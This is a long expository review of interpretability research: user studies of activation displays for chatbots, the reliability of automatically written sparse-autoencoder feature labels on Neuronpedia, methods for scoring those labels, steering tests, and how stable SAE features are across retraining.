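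Participants liked the display and trusted the chatbot more, but they did nothing differently, which for sceptics is close to the worst result a display could have. The extra trust is also strange because the scores, on average, showed less empathy and honesty, and more sycophancy, than participants had expected from the chatbots they designed. People may be responding more to being able to see inside the chatbot than to what they see. MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview for the general public, describes the tool as one that lets "everyday users glimpse inside an AI's neural network", though users saw a summary of eight traits that the researchers had picked.

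However, the evidence that the display raised trust is weak. Of ten questionnaire comparisons between the groups, only trust after the chat differed significantly. The group with the display had been slightly more trusting before they saw it, though that gap could easily be chance. The change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437).

Karny and colleagues are more positive, suggesting that people trusted the system more because they had measurable evidence that their prompts affected the model. They argue that the display did not make people overconfident, since participants' confidence in predicting the model's behaviour did not rise. They also suspect that the task was too easy for the display to matter, because most sensible prompts produce an acceptable emotional-support chatbot. One participant had explicitly asked for honesty,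 noticed that the display showed it as a low priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. The display was a useful warning for that person, but this is a single comment.

The study could not show whether the display improved anyone's predictions, because participants made them before seeing it. Afterwards they only rated how well they thought they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

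### Watching a chatbot change during a conversation

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) filled this gap with a larger experiment. The 246 participants read a system prompt written by the researchers instead of designing their own chatbot. They predicted how the chatbot, which ran on Llama 3.1 8B, would score on six traits, talked to it for ten minutes and then rated the same traits again. One prompt set up an obedient assistant and the other a bold character who would play any role.

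Everyone went through this once without a display, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. For a second session with the other prompt, the researchers assigned participants at random to three groups:

- 81 people again had only a list of traits with definitions.
- 85 people saw a static sunburst, calculated from the system prompt, which stayed the same throughout the chat.
- 80 people saw a live sunburst that changed after every message, with a chart of how a chosen trait had moved so far. After each message, an alert pointed out the trait that had changed most.

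The researchers measured accuracy as the typical distance between a person's ratings and the activation scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1:

error = √( (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² )

The sum covers the six traits. Someone who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5. Because the formula squares each distance, one large mistake counts for more than several small ones.

In the session without a display, the average error was between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the prompt and the comparison, and talking to the chatbot didn't reduce it. For the assistant, the error rose from 0.57 when people had only read the prompt to 0.64 after ten minutes of conversation. For the role-play character, it rose from 0.63 to 0.69. The later ratings had a slightly harder target, the average score over the whole chat, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that people learn how a model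 works simply by using it.

In the second session, people with either display had smaller errors than people without one (d = −0.36). Here d is the gap between two group averages divided by the usual spread between people, and a negative value means less error. If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. People with the live display also had smaller errors than people with the static one (d = −0.32). Most of the benefit came with the role-play character, whose scores changed more during a conversation.

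The live display's advantage is the less secure finding. It appeared when the researchers compared ratings with the average score over the chat, their main measure, but not with the starting or final score. They did not preregister their hypotheses. A repeat with 80 to 85 people per group would have only about an even chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The live version also combined several elements, and the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

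### An answer key taken from the display

The researchers scored participants against the same activation readings that the display showed. This matters most for the predictions made before the chat. In the second session, people in the display groups had the sunburst beside the rating form, so they could see the scores that counted as correct. Their advantage here was the largest in the study (d = −0.49). Karny and colleagues treat this result mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

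They argue that the ratings made after the chat are different because nobody saw the average score on screen, so participants had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation. This is a fair reply to the charge of copying, and the static chart illustrates it well, since it could be badly out of date by the end. One participant with the static chart, P146, saw an empathy score of +0.08 but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy −0.7. The model's empathy score had dropped to about −0.5 after P146 changed the subject to personal finance. Another participant, P234, used the static chart as a guide, hardly changed their ratings after the chat, and had one of the larger errors.

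The reply doesn't address the other problem, whether the scores themselves are right. Suppose people guess a room's temperature, and a researcher marks their guesses against a thermometer that only one group can see. That group will do better even if the thermometer reads five degrees too high. Having to average several readings makes the task harder, but the guesses are still marked against the same thermometer.

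One participant, P224, had the live display but preferred to judge the chatbot from its replies, saying they could tell from the text whether it was honest or toxic. The chatbot had given advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. P224 found it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the maximum empathy rating, +1. The activation score for empathy had been negative after every message, averaging −0.38, so the researchers counted this as a miss of 1.38. Even with perfect ratings on the other five traits, that miss would give an overall error of 0.56.

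Karny and colleagues treat P224 as someone who ignored useful information. They scored the model's activations instead of rating its text because, in their view, the wording can hide a model's disposition. For example, a model may be disposed to flatter the user without this showing in its reply. On this view, the chatbot sounded kind while its internal state was not empathetic. But P224 may have been right and the score wrong, and the experiment cannot show which. The researchers calculate the score at the last token of the user's message, before the reply exists, so it predicts the reply rather than measuring it.

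The scores closely followed the strength of the trait requested in the system prompt, which explained at least 90% of the variation for all six traits. Three people also rated 60 of these prompts, and their ratings were on average about one point out of ten from the intended strength. Both checks used prompts that describe a trait outright. In a separate simulation, messages designed to provoke each trait generally moved the scores in the right direction, though sometimes barely. Messages meant to make the assistant sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06, while those meant to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66. None of these tests establishes that a negative score means an unempathetic reply in an ordinary chat about audiobooks.

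The experiment therefore provides good evidence that ordinary people can read a display of activations and use it when they judge a chatbot. It provides much weaker evidence that the display helps them judge the chatbot's behaviour better. Researchers could test this by asking independent readers to rate the same conversations without seeing any scores, or by asking participants to predict what the chatbot will say next. If people with the display still did better, the worry about the answer key would largely disappear.

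### Confidence and trust

The results on confidence don't have this weakness because they rely on self-reports. Among people without a display, confidence in their ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 on a seven-point scale during the study, and trust in it rose by 0.27, although their predictions did not become more accurate. Neither rating rose in the groups with a display. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display tempers overconfidence.

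"Tempers" is a fair word if it isn't taken to mean that confidence fell. Confidence stayed about level in the groups with a display and rose in the group without one. The researchers base the claim on a significant rise in one group and no rise in the others, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the changes. Still, the result goes against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that a glimpse inside a model automatically makes people overconfident, because the groups with a display did not gain confidence.

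In the MIT study of chatbot designers, people with the display reported more trust at the end, while in the larger MIT experiment trust rose among people without a display. The designers were looking at something they had made, and one wrote of being "so proud" of the chatbot. A chart that seems to confirm your own work may have a different effect from one that tracks a stranger's. The larger experiment also gave people a live chart that could contradict their impressions while they were talking. Either difference might explain the results, as might chance, so it is too early to say whether such displays raise or lower trust.

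The MIT group has since worked with Neuronpedia, which announced the Drift Calibrator in October 2026 as a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab. The name suggests a connection with the experiment on changing chatbots, since the researchers use "drift" for a change in behaviour over a conversation and "calibration" for the accuracy of people's ratings. Neuronpedia lists it as "UI research" and does not say whether it is the interface that the 246 people used. If it is, it would be the only display on the site tested in a randomised experiment, and that evidence would not extend to the site's feature pages.

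### A chatbot's picture of its user, and professionals' mistakes

TalkTuner (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows users a chatbot's inferences about them and how confident it is. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes it as a prototype dashboard on top of Meta's Llama model, from the lab of Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg. The dashboard gets this information from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one property, such as a user's age group, from a model's activations. Users can also change these inferences. Karny and colleagues report that the dashboard improved users' ratings of the chatbot's transparency and of their experience with it.

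Those ratings show that people liked the dashboard and felt that they could see more. In the study of chatbot designers, participants also rated the display as very helpful, but their behaviour did not change. One advantage of TalkTuner for teaching is that users know the truth about themselves. A student will notice if the dashboard gets their age wrong, whereas no visitor can tell from experience whether a feature in layer 20 really represents award names. But the student won't know whether the model has their age wrong or the probe has misread the model.

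Even experts can make mistakes with interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed and interviewed 11 practitioners and surveyed 197 data scientists about two popular tools, which chart how much each input, such as a person's age or income, contributes to a model's prediction. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

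The five students who used SAEfarer, by contrast, reported that some features were poor. But they had all worked on interpretability, they had a tutorial and practice questions first, and a researcher was watching. The data scientists in Kaur's study knew how to build models, which is a different skill from reading an explanation of one. A computer science student who opens Neuronpedia is probably closer to the data scientists, because general knowledge of machine learning is not enough to tell what a label or a list of promoted tokens leaves out.

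### From chatbot users to students

Researchers who study how people use computers distinguish functional mental models, which cover what a system does, from structural ones, which cover how its parts produce that behaviour. Karny and colleagues hope their display will help users build structural models, but they asked users to judge how empathetic or toxic a chatbot is, and a person could do that perfectly without knowing what an activation is. Students who browse features are meant to learn about structure, such as how a concept can be a direction or why one feature can respond to both coffee and coffins. None of the experiments tested that kind of knowledge.

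A feature page is also harder to interpret than a sunburst. The MIT researchers decided what each of their directions should mean and then tested whether it did, so a visitor to the sunburst can take the word "empathy" more or less at face value. Neuronpedia's labels are a language model's guesses about directions the SAE has already found, and visitors shouldn't take them at face value. So the MIT results probably overstate how well beginners would interpret feature pages on their own.

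The participants also had reasons to pay attention. They were paid, they were told to watch how the chatbot's personality changed, and those with a display got a guided introduction to it. A student with a good teacher has similar support, but a person who follows a link to the Golden Gate Bridge feature does not. But the MIT sessions lasted ten minutes, and a course could give students weeks to get used to the displays. The researchers suggest that benefits might grow with practice.

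Some of the results should carry over anyway. P234 accepted an initial chart and kept to it even though the conversation contradicted it. The label at the top of a feature page also comes first and never changes, and early players of the Neuronpedia game worried about its influence. Students are probably susceptible to it too. A class may also enjoy an hour on Neuronpedia without learning much, so teachers should be careful with course feedback. In the study of chatbot designers, participants rated the display nearly six out of seven for helpfulness, but the researchers found no sign that it had helped them with the task.

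Karny and colleagues also raise the risk that people may come to depend on a display and get worse at judging a model without it. Their own experiments can't detect this because the researchers never retested people without the display. This may not matter much for chatbot users, who could always have the display, but it matters a great deal for students, because the aim of a lesson is what the student can do afterwards.

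### A study that would settle the question

A good study would randomly assign beginners to three groups and give each the same amount of time. One group would use live feature pages, with the test box and steering. Another would get the same features on paper, with only the label and top examples. The third would read a well-written explanation of features and SAEs, with no features to browse. Comparing the live pages with the paper ones would test Goodfire's claim about hands-on use, and comparing either with the explanation would show whether browsing adds anything to ordinary reading. A fourth group could use pages that make them think before they see the label.

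Everyone would take a test before the lesson, immediately after it and a month later, without access to the site. Some questions would cover how models work, for instance whether every concept has exactly one feature. Others would show students an unfamiliar feature and ask which of several new sentences it fires on, or what the model would write with the feature suppressed. Researchers could get the answers by running the model, since using the label as the answer key would repeat the problem in the MIT experiment. About half of the features should have misleading labels, like the coffee feature that also fires on "coffin".

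Students would also say how sure they were of each answer. A student who is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Comparing confidence with accuracy would let researchers separate people who have learned something from people who only feel that they have, which a satisfaction survey cannot do.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the 246-person experiment, the study would need about 120 people in each group, plus extra to allow for those who don't return after a month. This is quite feasible, since Neuronpedia has the pages and the MIT group has already run a randomised experiment two-thirds that size.

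The supporters would expect people who used live pages to do better than the readers a month later, and to be less sure of their answers when a label is misleading. The critics would expect them to do no better than the readers but to be more confident, especially about the features with bad labels.

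## Whether the examples and label describe the feature

Anyone who wants to build a lesson or an experiment around misleading labels first has to find out which labels are misleading. This is hard to do from a feature page because the label and the top examples usually agree, since a language model wrote the label after reading strongly activating passages much like the ones displayed. Their agreement doesn't show whether the label also fits the rest of the text on which the feature fires, or whether the feature changes the output of the model being studied in the way a reader would expect from the label.

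### How a label gets written

In OpenAI's 2023 method, the labeling model receives strongly activating passages, with each token's activation, and writes a phrase describing the feature. It does not receive the SAE's weights or the rest of the text on which the feature fires. Researchers still use much the same method. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a version that takes the 32 tokens around each passage's peak activation, marks the strongly activating stretch, rounds the activations to a scale from 0 to 10, and prompts a Gemini model for one concise description.

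Lin's June 2025 method, which adds the promoted tokens and the tokens that come next, also prompts for very short labels. An older label for one feature in Gemma 2 2B mixed locations, political words and code. The feature promotes tokens that are names of cities, and the new method reduced the label to "cities". Another feature's 23-word label became "sounds". Lin ran the method on the last ten layers of Gemma 2 2B, and visitors see the resulting labels by default when they point at a feature in an attribution graph.

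A shorter label is easier to read, but a single word doesn't show whether it describes what a feature promotes or the text on which it fires. "Cities" describes what the feature promotes, while many older labels describe the text. The "say 8" label is also less certain than it looks. Lin notes that the tokens this feature promotes had nothing to do with the number 8, so the label rests only on the fact that an 8 followed each of the strongest activations. The feature may push the model towards "8" through later layers, an effect the list of promoted tokens leaves out, or it may just fire where an 8 tends to come next.

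Neuronpedia has since added a method that gives the labeling model fewer instructions and relies more on its judgement. One feature page for Gemma 2 9B shows labels from both methods. The older label is "terms and concepts related to JSON data handling and API requests", and the newer one is "synthesize json api requests". "Synthesize" is among the tokens the feature most promotes, but so are the programming terms "omitempty" and "setRequest", and "synthesize" is a keyword in the programming language Objective-C. The labeling model may have mistaken a piece of code for an English verb.

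The label for one feature, from layer 5 of a Gemma 3 model, shows how little the labeling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sometimes has to work with. The software saved the labeling model's full reasoning instead of a short answer. According to Neuronpedia, the feature's ten strongest tokens were "Lookout", "alan", "something", "DIAG", "locked" four times and "time" twice. The tokens it promotes came from several scripts and had no obvious theme. The reasoning includes one possible explanation, a specific word followed by its expected continuation, which describes almost any word in any text. The entry breaks off before the reasoning reaches a final answer. If the software had saved only a final answer, visitors would have seen a short phrase and no sign of the difficulty.

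### Two labels for one feature

Feature 24,299 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has two labels on Neuronpedia, both generated with the same method. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is "references to high density or concentration", and GPT-4o mini's is "references to population density and its implications". If the second label were right, the feature would fire on a sentence about a dense city but not on one about dense fog.

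The page's technical details rule this out. The SAE reads the residual stream before the model's first layer, where the vector for each token depends only on the token and its position. No attention head has moved information between tokens yet, so the feature cannot respond differently to "dense" because the next word is "city" rather than "fog". Perhaps many of the passages given to GPT-4o mini happened to be about population. The promoted tokens fit the broader label better, since "dense" (3.57) and "densely" (2.20) lead a list that includes "thick", "lush" and "fluffy". The list also includes "sparse" (1.81), so even "high density" may be too narrow. A visitor could check by typing "sparse" into the test box.

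In this case the older and weaker model wrote the better label. A reader should treat each label as one model's guess from a handful of passages, and test both labels when two disagree. Agreement between labels is weaker evidence than it appears, because the labeling models often read the same passages.

Labels for the same feature can also describe different kinds of things. For a feature in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists the labels "con", from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and "science/tech", from GPT-4.1 nano, both written with the June 2025 method. The passage beside them includes the words "study population was non-consecutively included". The first label apparently describes the letters and the second the subject. Typing "consecutive" into a sentence about cooking would help to show which of these the feature responds to.

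### What the strongest examples leave out

The Llama 3.1 8B feature whose label is about interpreting machine learning models fires rarely enough to illustrate the selection problem fully. Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.012% for the feature and a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens in total. If Neuronpedia measured the density on that sample, the feature fired on about 377 tokens.

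Suppose that the page shows 20 top examples, that each contains one firing, and that all 20 fit the label. Suppose also that 40% of the other 357 firings fit it. Then

share that fits = (20 + 0.40 × 357) / 377 ≈ 43%

A visitor who read every example would find that the label fit all of them, even though it fits less than half of the feature's firings. Both the 20 and the 40% are assumptions. A visitor can replace the 20 by counting the passages on the page, but even 40 examples that all fit the label would raise the total only to 46%. The 40% matters much more, and strong examples provide no direct evidence about it.

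The same assumptions give different results for features of different densities:

| Feature | Density | Firings in the sample | Share of firings in 20 top examples | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON and API requests (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.002% | about 63 | 32% | 59% |
| Interpreting machine learning models (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.012% | about 377 | 5% | 43% |
| Density (GPT-2 Small) | 0.021% | about 661 | 3% | 42% |
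| Cats (GPT-2 Small) | 0.068% | about 2,139 | 1% | 41% |

The top examples are a very small part of a common feature's firings, so whether the label describes the feature depends almost entirely on the weaker ones. A random sample of those would be far more informative than the top examples. If the label fitted 20 out of 50 randomly chosen firings, a visitor could estimate that it fits 40% of all such firings, give or take about 14 percentage points.

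Some displays already sample weaker activations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has a dashboard for directions in GPT-2 that divides each direction's activations into intervals and shows passages from each interval, along with its share of the activations. A concept browser from Stanford NLP also shows passages from other intervals after the top activations. Learners can use these pages to see at which activation levels a label stops fitting the text.

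Even the top examples depend on which text was searched. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes passages to activate a chosen direction. The researchers tested it on 512 SAE features and kept the best of eight attempts for each. For 31% of the features, the written passage produced a higher activation than anything in 10 million tokens of text, about three times the usual Neuronpedia sample. A feature may therefore respond more strongly to other text than to the top example on its page.

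Using only the top examples also makes the labels worse. EleutherAI found in 2024 that labels written from the top examples alone scored lower than labels written from examples across the whole activation range, because they were too narrow to cover the weaker activations. EleutherAI notes that this makes sense, since the scoring also used examples from the whole range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling across the range as typical practice, but other 2026 papers still use only the top examples.

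### Scoring a label

A label can fail in two ways. It can leave out text on which the feature fires, or it can cover text on which the feature stays silent. Researchers measure these failures as recall and precision:

recall = firings that fit the label / all firings

precision = firings that fit the label / all text that fits the label

EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose it fires 100 times in a sample, 60 times after "don't" and 40 times after "won't", and that "stop" occurs 1,000 times. The label "the word 'stop'" has 100% recall but only 10% precision. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has 100% precision and 60% recall. The 43% in the Llama feature example is recall.

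OpenAI's 2023 work introduced simulation scoring. A language model receives only the label and a text, and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

Here ā and p̄ are the averages, and a score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations. This method can give a high score to a label that is far too broad. For example, if a text of 20 tokens contains "stop" twice and the feature fires on only one of them, a model given the broad label predicts a firing on both. Half of its positive predictions are wrong, but the correlation is still 0.69 because the model is right about the other 18 tokens. If the text contains "stop" only once, the broad label can get a perfect score.

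EleutherAI proposed simpler tests, including detection, in which a judge model reads the label and a few passages and picks the passages on which it expects the feature to fire. For each feature, the researchers drew 50 passages on which it fired, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which it did not. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firing passages that the judge accepts and the share of non-firing passages that it rejects. A judge that accepted every passage would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

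In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. This is meant to catch labels that have the right topic but the wrong token. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61, and EleutherAI estimated that simulation would cost nearly forty times as much. Both tests were still in use in 2026, including on the 512 features in the activation inversion paper.

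EleutherAI acknowledged that scores were lower on passages with weak activations. It also acknowledged that fuzzing failed badly at its main purpose, since the judge could not recognise wrongly marked passages even though the researchers had chosen the wrong tokens at random. The 20 silent passages in detection are also too easy. If "stop" appears in one random passage in a hundred, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 contains it, and the overly broad label loses no points. A harder test uses passages from similar features, as Goodfire did. EleutherAI tried something like this but considered the results too preliminary to include in its main findings.

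These flaws complicate EleutherAI's result about sampling. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range may well be broader, and the tests reward breadth more reliably than they penalise it. The advantage is probably real, because it appeared on the weak activations that narrow labels miss, but the scores don't measure how much precision the labels lost.

A more demanding test is to write new text from the label and see whether the feature fires, as a visitor does in the test box. EleutherAI asked a model to write ten such sentences for each of 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of the labels the sentences did not activate the feature. The label could be wrong, or the model could have written poor examples of it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples in which a better label solved the problem. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions,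 but text written from that label produced no activation, while text about the programming language Dart and its tools produced high activations. For another feature, an existing labeling method suggested third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to promote the paper's own method, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

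Only some labels on Neuronpedia have scores. According to Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 produced them, and clicking on a score shows how the model arrived at it. On a recent page for a feature about sample sizes in a small model called Pythia, Neuronpedia shows "No Scores" for the label and offers an "Intrusion Detection" test. In tests with this name, a judge usually has to find the passage that does not belong with the others, so the results measure whether the examples resemble one another, not whether the label is right. Label scores are also limited because SAEs trained on random models often get similar ones.

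People could also judge labels on more than the top examples if doing so cost less. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 paper on image-recognition networks, cuts the cost by a factor of about 40. Choosing the most informative inputs for human raters saves a factor of 13, and combining several people's ratings in a way that allows for their mistakes saves another factor of 3. Nothing in the approach seems specific to images, but reading a text passage takes longer than looking at an image.

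### When the feature is at fault

A visitor may type a sentence that fits the label and see no activation. The label may be wrong, but the feature itself can also be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolated the second possibility by leaving labels out. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it for ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that activated the feature its sensitivity.

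They tested an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not activate on at least half of the text that resembled their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

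The true share of unreliable features could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features in their sample. These features were too rare or stopped firing when the software shortened their examples. They think the exclusions may have biased the results towards simpler features. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not fire because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires instead. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, so a page from a larger and apparently better SAE is not necessarily more dependable.

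### What triggers a feature and what it does

Labels written from example passages describe when a feature fires, which depends on its encoder row. The feature's effect on the model depends on its decoder column and may not match the label. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such labels cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when a feature switches on or off. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates labels directly from a feature's direction, credits Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) with showing that labels based on examples can miss a feature's effects on the output.

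EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia that fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation in passages that had nothing in common. The labeling model could not explain the feature until it was given the tokens the feature promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself". The feature appears to make gendered pronouns more likely, whatever the current word is.

Detection scoring would handle the correct label badly. Given the label "promotes gendered pronouns" and a passage, the judge would have to work out whether Pythia was about to favour such a pronoun. A wrong label about common words could earn a higher score. This may also explain why EleutherAI found in 2024 that adding promoted tokens and other information to the prompt did not significantly improve label scores, while Lin adopted promoted tokens a year later. EleutherAI's scores measure how well a label predicts where a feature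 fires, and promoted tokens should be more useful for other purposes. EleutherAI's own explanation was that the model tended to overthink the extra information and write vaguer labels. Lin's announcement gives examples to support the new method but no scores.

Liu and Deng tried to measure how many features have a recognisable effect on particular tokens. Using only the weights, they looked for features whose ten most promoted tokens are similar in spelling and meaning, and whose effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B qualified. One such feature promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", so opposites can appear on the same list, as with "dense" and "sparse". This fraction depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, though a language model that judged the token lists separately mostly agreed with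 their classification.

In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers promote a coherent group of tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. Features that respond to a coherent group of input tokens are common in the early layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model. An ordinary label based on passages should therefore work best near the start of such a model, and a label based on promoted tokens near the end. A feature in the middle may do something that neither label describes, such as affecting which earlier tokens the next layer's attention heads draw information from.

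### Steering as a causal test

The list of promoted tokens covers only a feature's direct effect, so finding out what the feature really does requires changing it while the model runs. If the model's answer changes and nothing else has been altered, the feature's direction caused the change. Reading example passages cannot establish this. For the "say 8" feature, the obvious test is to set it to zero just before an 8 and see whether the score for "8" falls.

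Liu and Deng ran this kind of test on 100 features per layer with coherent promoted tokens, in several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they took the passage that activated it most, subtracted the feature's contribution (its activation times its direction), and measured how much the score of its top promoted token changed. As a control, they removed a feature of matched size that fired at the same position but had no coherent token group. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its typical effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control.

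A change of d points in a token's score multiplies its odds against any token whose score stays the same by eᵈ. A drop of 0.8 points cuts those odds by a factor of about 2.2, and a drop of 7.1 points by a factor of about 1,200. For the control, even a change of 0.13 points shifts the odds by only 14%. This is strong evidence that the promoted tokens on a page can reflect a real effect. However, Liu and Deng compared the size of the change, not its direction, and they used each feature's strongest passage, so the effect may be much weaker on an ordinary one.

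The steering controls on an explorer usually provide weaker evidence than this, because visitors tend to turn a feature up, often well beyond its normal range. If a feature never exceeds 10 in ordinary text, someone might set it to 100 and see the model start writing about cats. That shows the direction can produce talk of cats, but not that the model uses it that way at ordinary strengths. Suppressing a feature on text where it already fires is a better test, because it checks whether the model was using an activation that arose without intervention.

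Steering also doesn't test what activates a feature. When steering made Claude 3 Sonnet talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge, Anthropic had good evidence of the direction's effect. The demonstration alone did not establish that the feature fires on every mention of the bridge, or only on such mentions. Other directions might have had a similar effect, so a control matters. Failed experiments are also hard to interpret because, as Goodfire suspected, a model can compensate for a missing feature.

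AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Stanford researchers, compared steering with features to simpler ways of making a model's output reflect a chosen concept. The paper's title states the result: "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The simplest of these baselines is to ask for the concept in the prompt.

AxBench is a serious objection to SAE features as a way to control models, but a weaker one to using them as evidence, since a feature can have a real and specific effect and still be a clumsy way to get a result. A student can steer a model to find out what a feature does, and a prompt can't replace that experiment. But the benchmark is evidence against the idea, which an impressive demonstration can easily suggest, that researchers have found the model's own control for a concept. Some of the features' poor performance on the benchmark might also come from their labels. A feature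 chosen because its label mentions cats may recognise cats in the input but have little influence on the output.

### The case for automatic labels

Supporters of automatic labels mostly accept these criticisms but think nobody needs to make the claim being criticized. Lin and Bloom, in *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, called OpenAI's method imperfect but "a useful start", and relied on the live test box to check a researcher's interpretation of a feature.

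The strongest practical argument for automated labels is that no group of people could read the pages for 1.5 million features. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labeling that many GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Neuronpedia's search works partly by comparing a visitor's words with the labels. A wrong label may send the visitor to an irrelevant page, but a roughly correct one can lead them to a feature they would never have found otherwise.

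It is also unclear whether people would write better labels than language models. In EleutherAI's study, language models labeled 350 features and one of the researchers labeled 35, and the explanations were similar in quality. The human sample is small, and EleutherAI points out that people don't write labels to maximise detection and fuzzing scores, so the scores might underrate good human labels.

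Many of the faults also have known remedies. Labeling models can be given the promoted tokens and examples from the whole activation range, and they can write text to test their own labels. SAEVerbalizer (Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that propose a label, test it against the feature's activations and revise it. EleutherAI wanted to use cheap labels to find interesting features and then more expensive methods to investigate them.

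This defence of labels is convincing for researchers who treat them as search terms and then test the feature, but less so for newcomers, who see the label at the top of the page and may never type anything into the test box. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the prompt for a model that was writing passages similar to a feature's examples. This made the passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise. Students may also do better with the examples alone.

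## Whether features and neurons are clean, stable units

A label can accurately describe a feature that the model doesn't use. Neurons are part of the model, but SAE features come from training a separate SAE, whose size and sparsity penalty are chosen by whoever trains it. To find out how much of a feature comes from the model and how much from the SAE, researchers have changed one while keeping the other fixed.

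### SAEs on a model that has learned nothing

The most drastic version of this test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. In 2025 researchers did this to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the randomised models, had a language model label the features and scored the labels in the usual way. In one version they kept the trained vectors for individual tokens and randomised everything after them. In many of these settings, the labels scored about as well as labels for the trained models, and the SAEs rebuilt the activations about as accurately.

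SAE features from a randomly initialized model can get good labels because the model still gives each token its own vector and carries that vector through its layers. An SAE only has to recover these vectors, so it can learn a feature that fires on "file" and little else. A labeling model calls this feature "the word 'file'", and the label scores well because it is accurate. The researchers speculate that text may already have the structure SAEs are designed to find, with many possible items but few present at once, and that a random network largely preserves it. They also raise the possibility that random layers add such structure.

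An average label score can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose one SAE has only single-word features, which score 0.85 on average. In another, half the features respond to single words and score 0.95, while the other half respond to subtler things, such as sarcasm, and score 0.75 because a judge finds them harder to predict. Both SAEs average 0.85, but only the second has captured much of what the model learned. The researchers conclude that the usual averages often can't show whether an SAE has found these complex features. They want others to check their methods against a suitable null model, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

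They think some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation and are not artefacts. The coffee feature that also fired on German and Japanese translations is a likely example, because a random model has no way to connect words that share no letters. Visitors to a feature page can likewise infer that a feature that responds to a paraphrase or a translation probably reflects something the model learned.

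### One model, two sets of features

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI showed that an SAE retrained from new random starting values learns different features. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another and counted the pair as shared if the two nearly matched. Only about 30% of features were shared when the SAEs had 131,000 features for one layer's MLP in Llama 3 8B. If Neuronpedia replaced one of these SAEs with the other, more than 90,000 pages would show features with no close match in the first SAE.

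Paulo and Belrose found the same result in three models and two text datasets. SAEs trained with the older penalty, the sum of the feature activations, were more stable than the newer top-k SAEs.

Instability alone does not make the unshared features false. Two botanists who each list some of a forest's plants will produce different lists of real species. Ecologists use the overlap between such lists to estimate how many species there are, and the same formula works here, on the generous assumption that each SAE draws at random from one pool of real features:

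size of pool ≈ (131,072 × 131,072) / 39,322 ≈ 437,000

The 30% figure fits two readings. One is that each SAE found less than a third of what was there. The less favorable one is that the two SAEs divided the same activations differently, and that many of those divisions have no special significance in the model.

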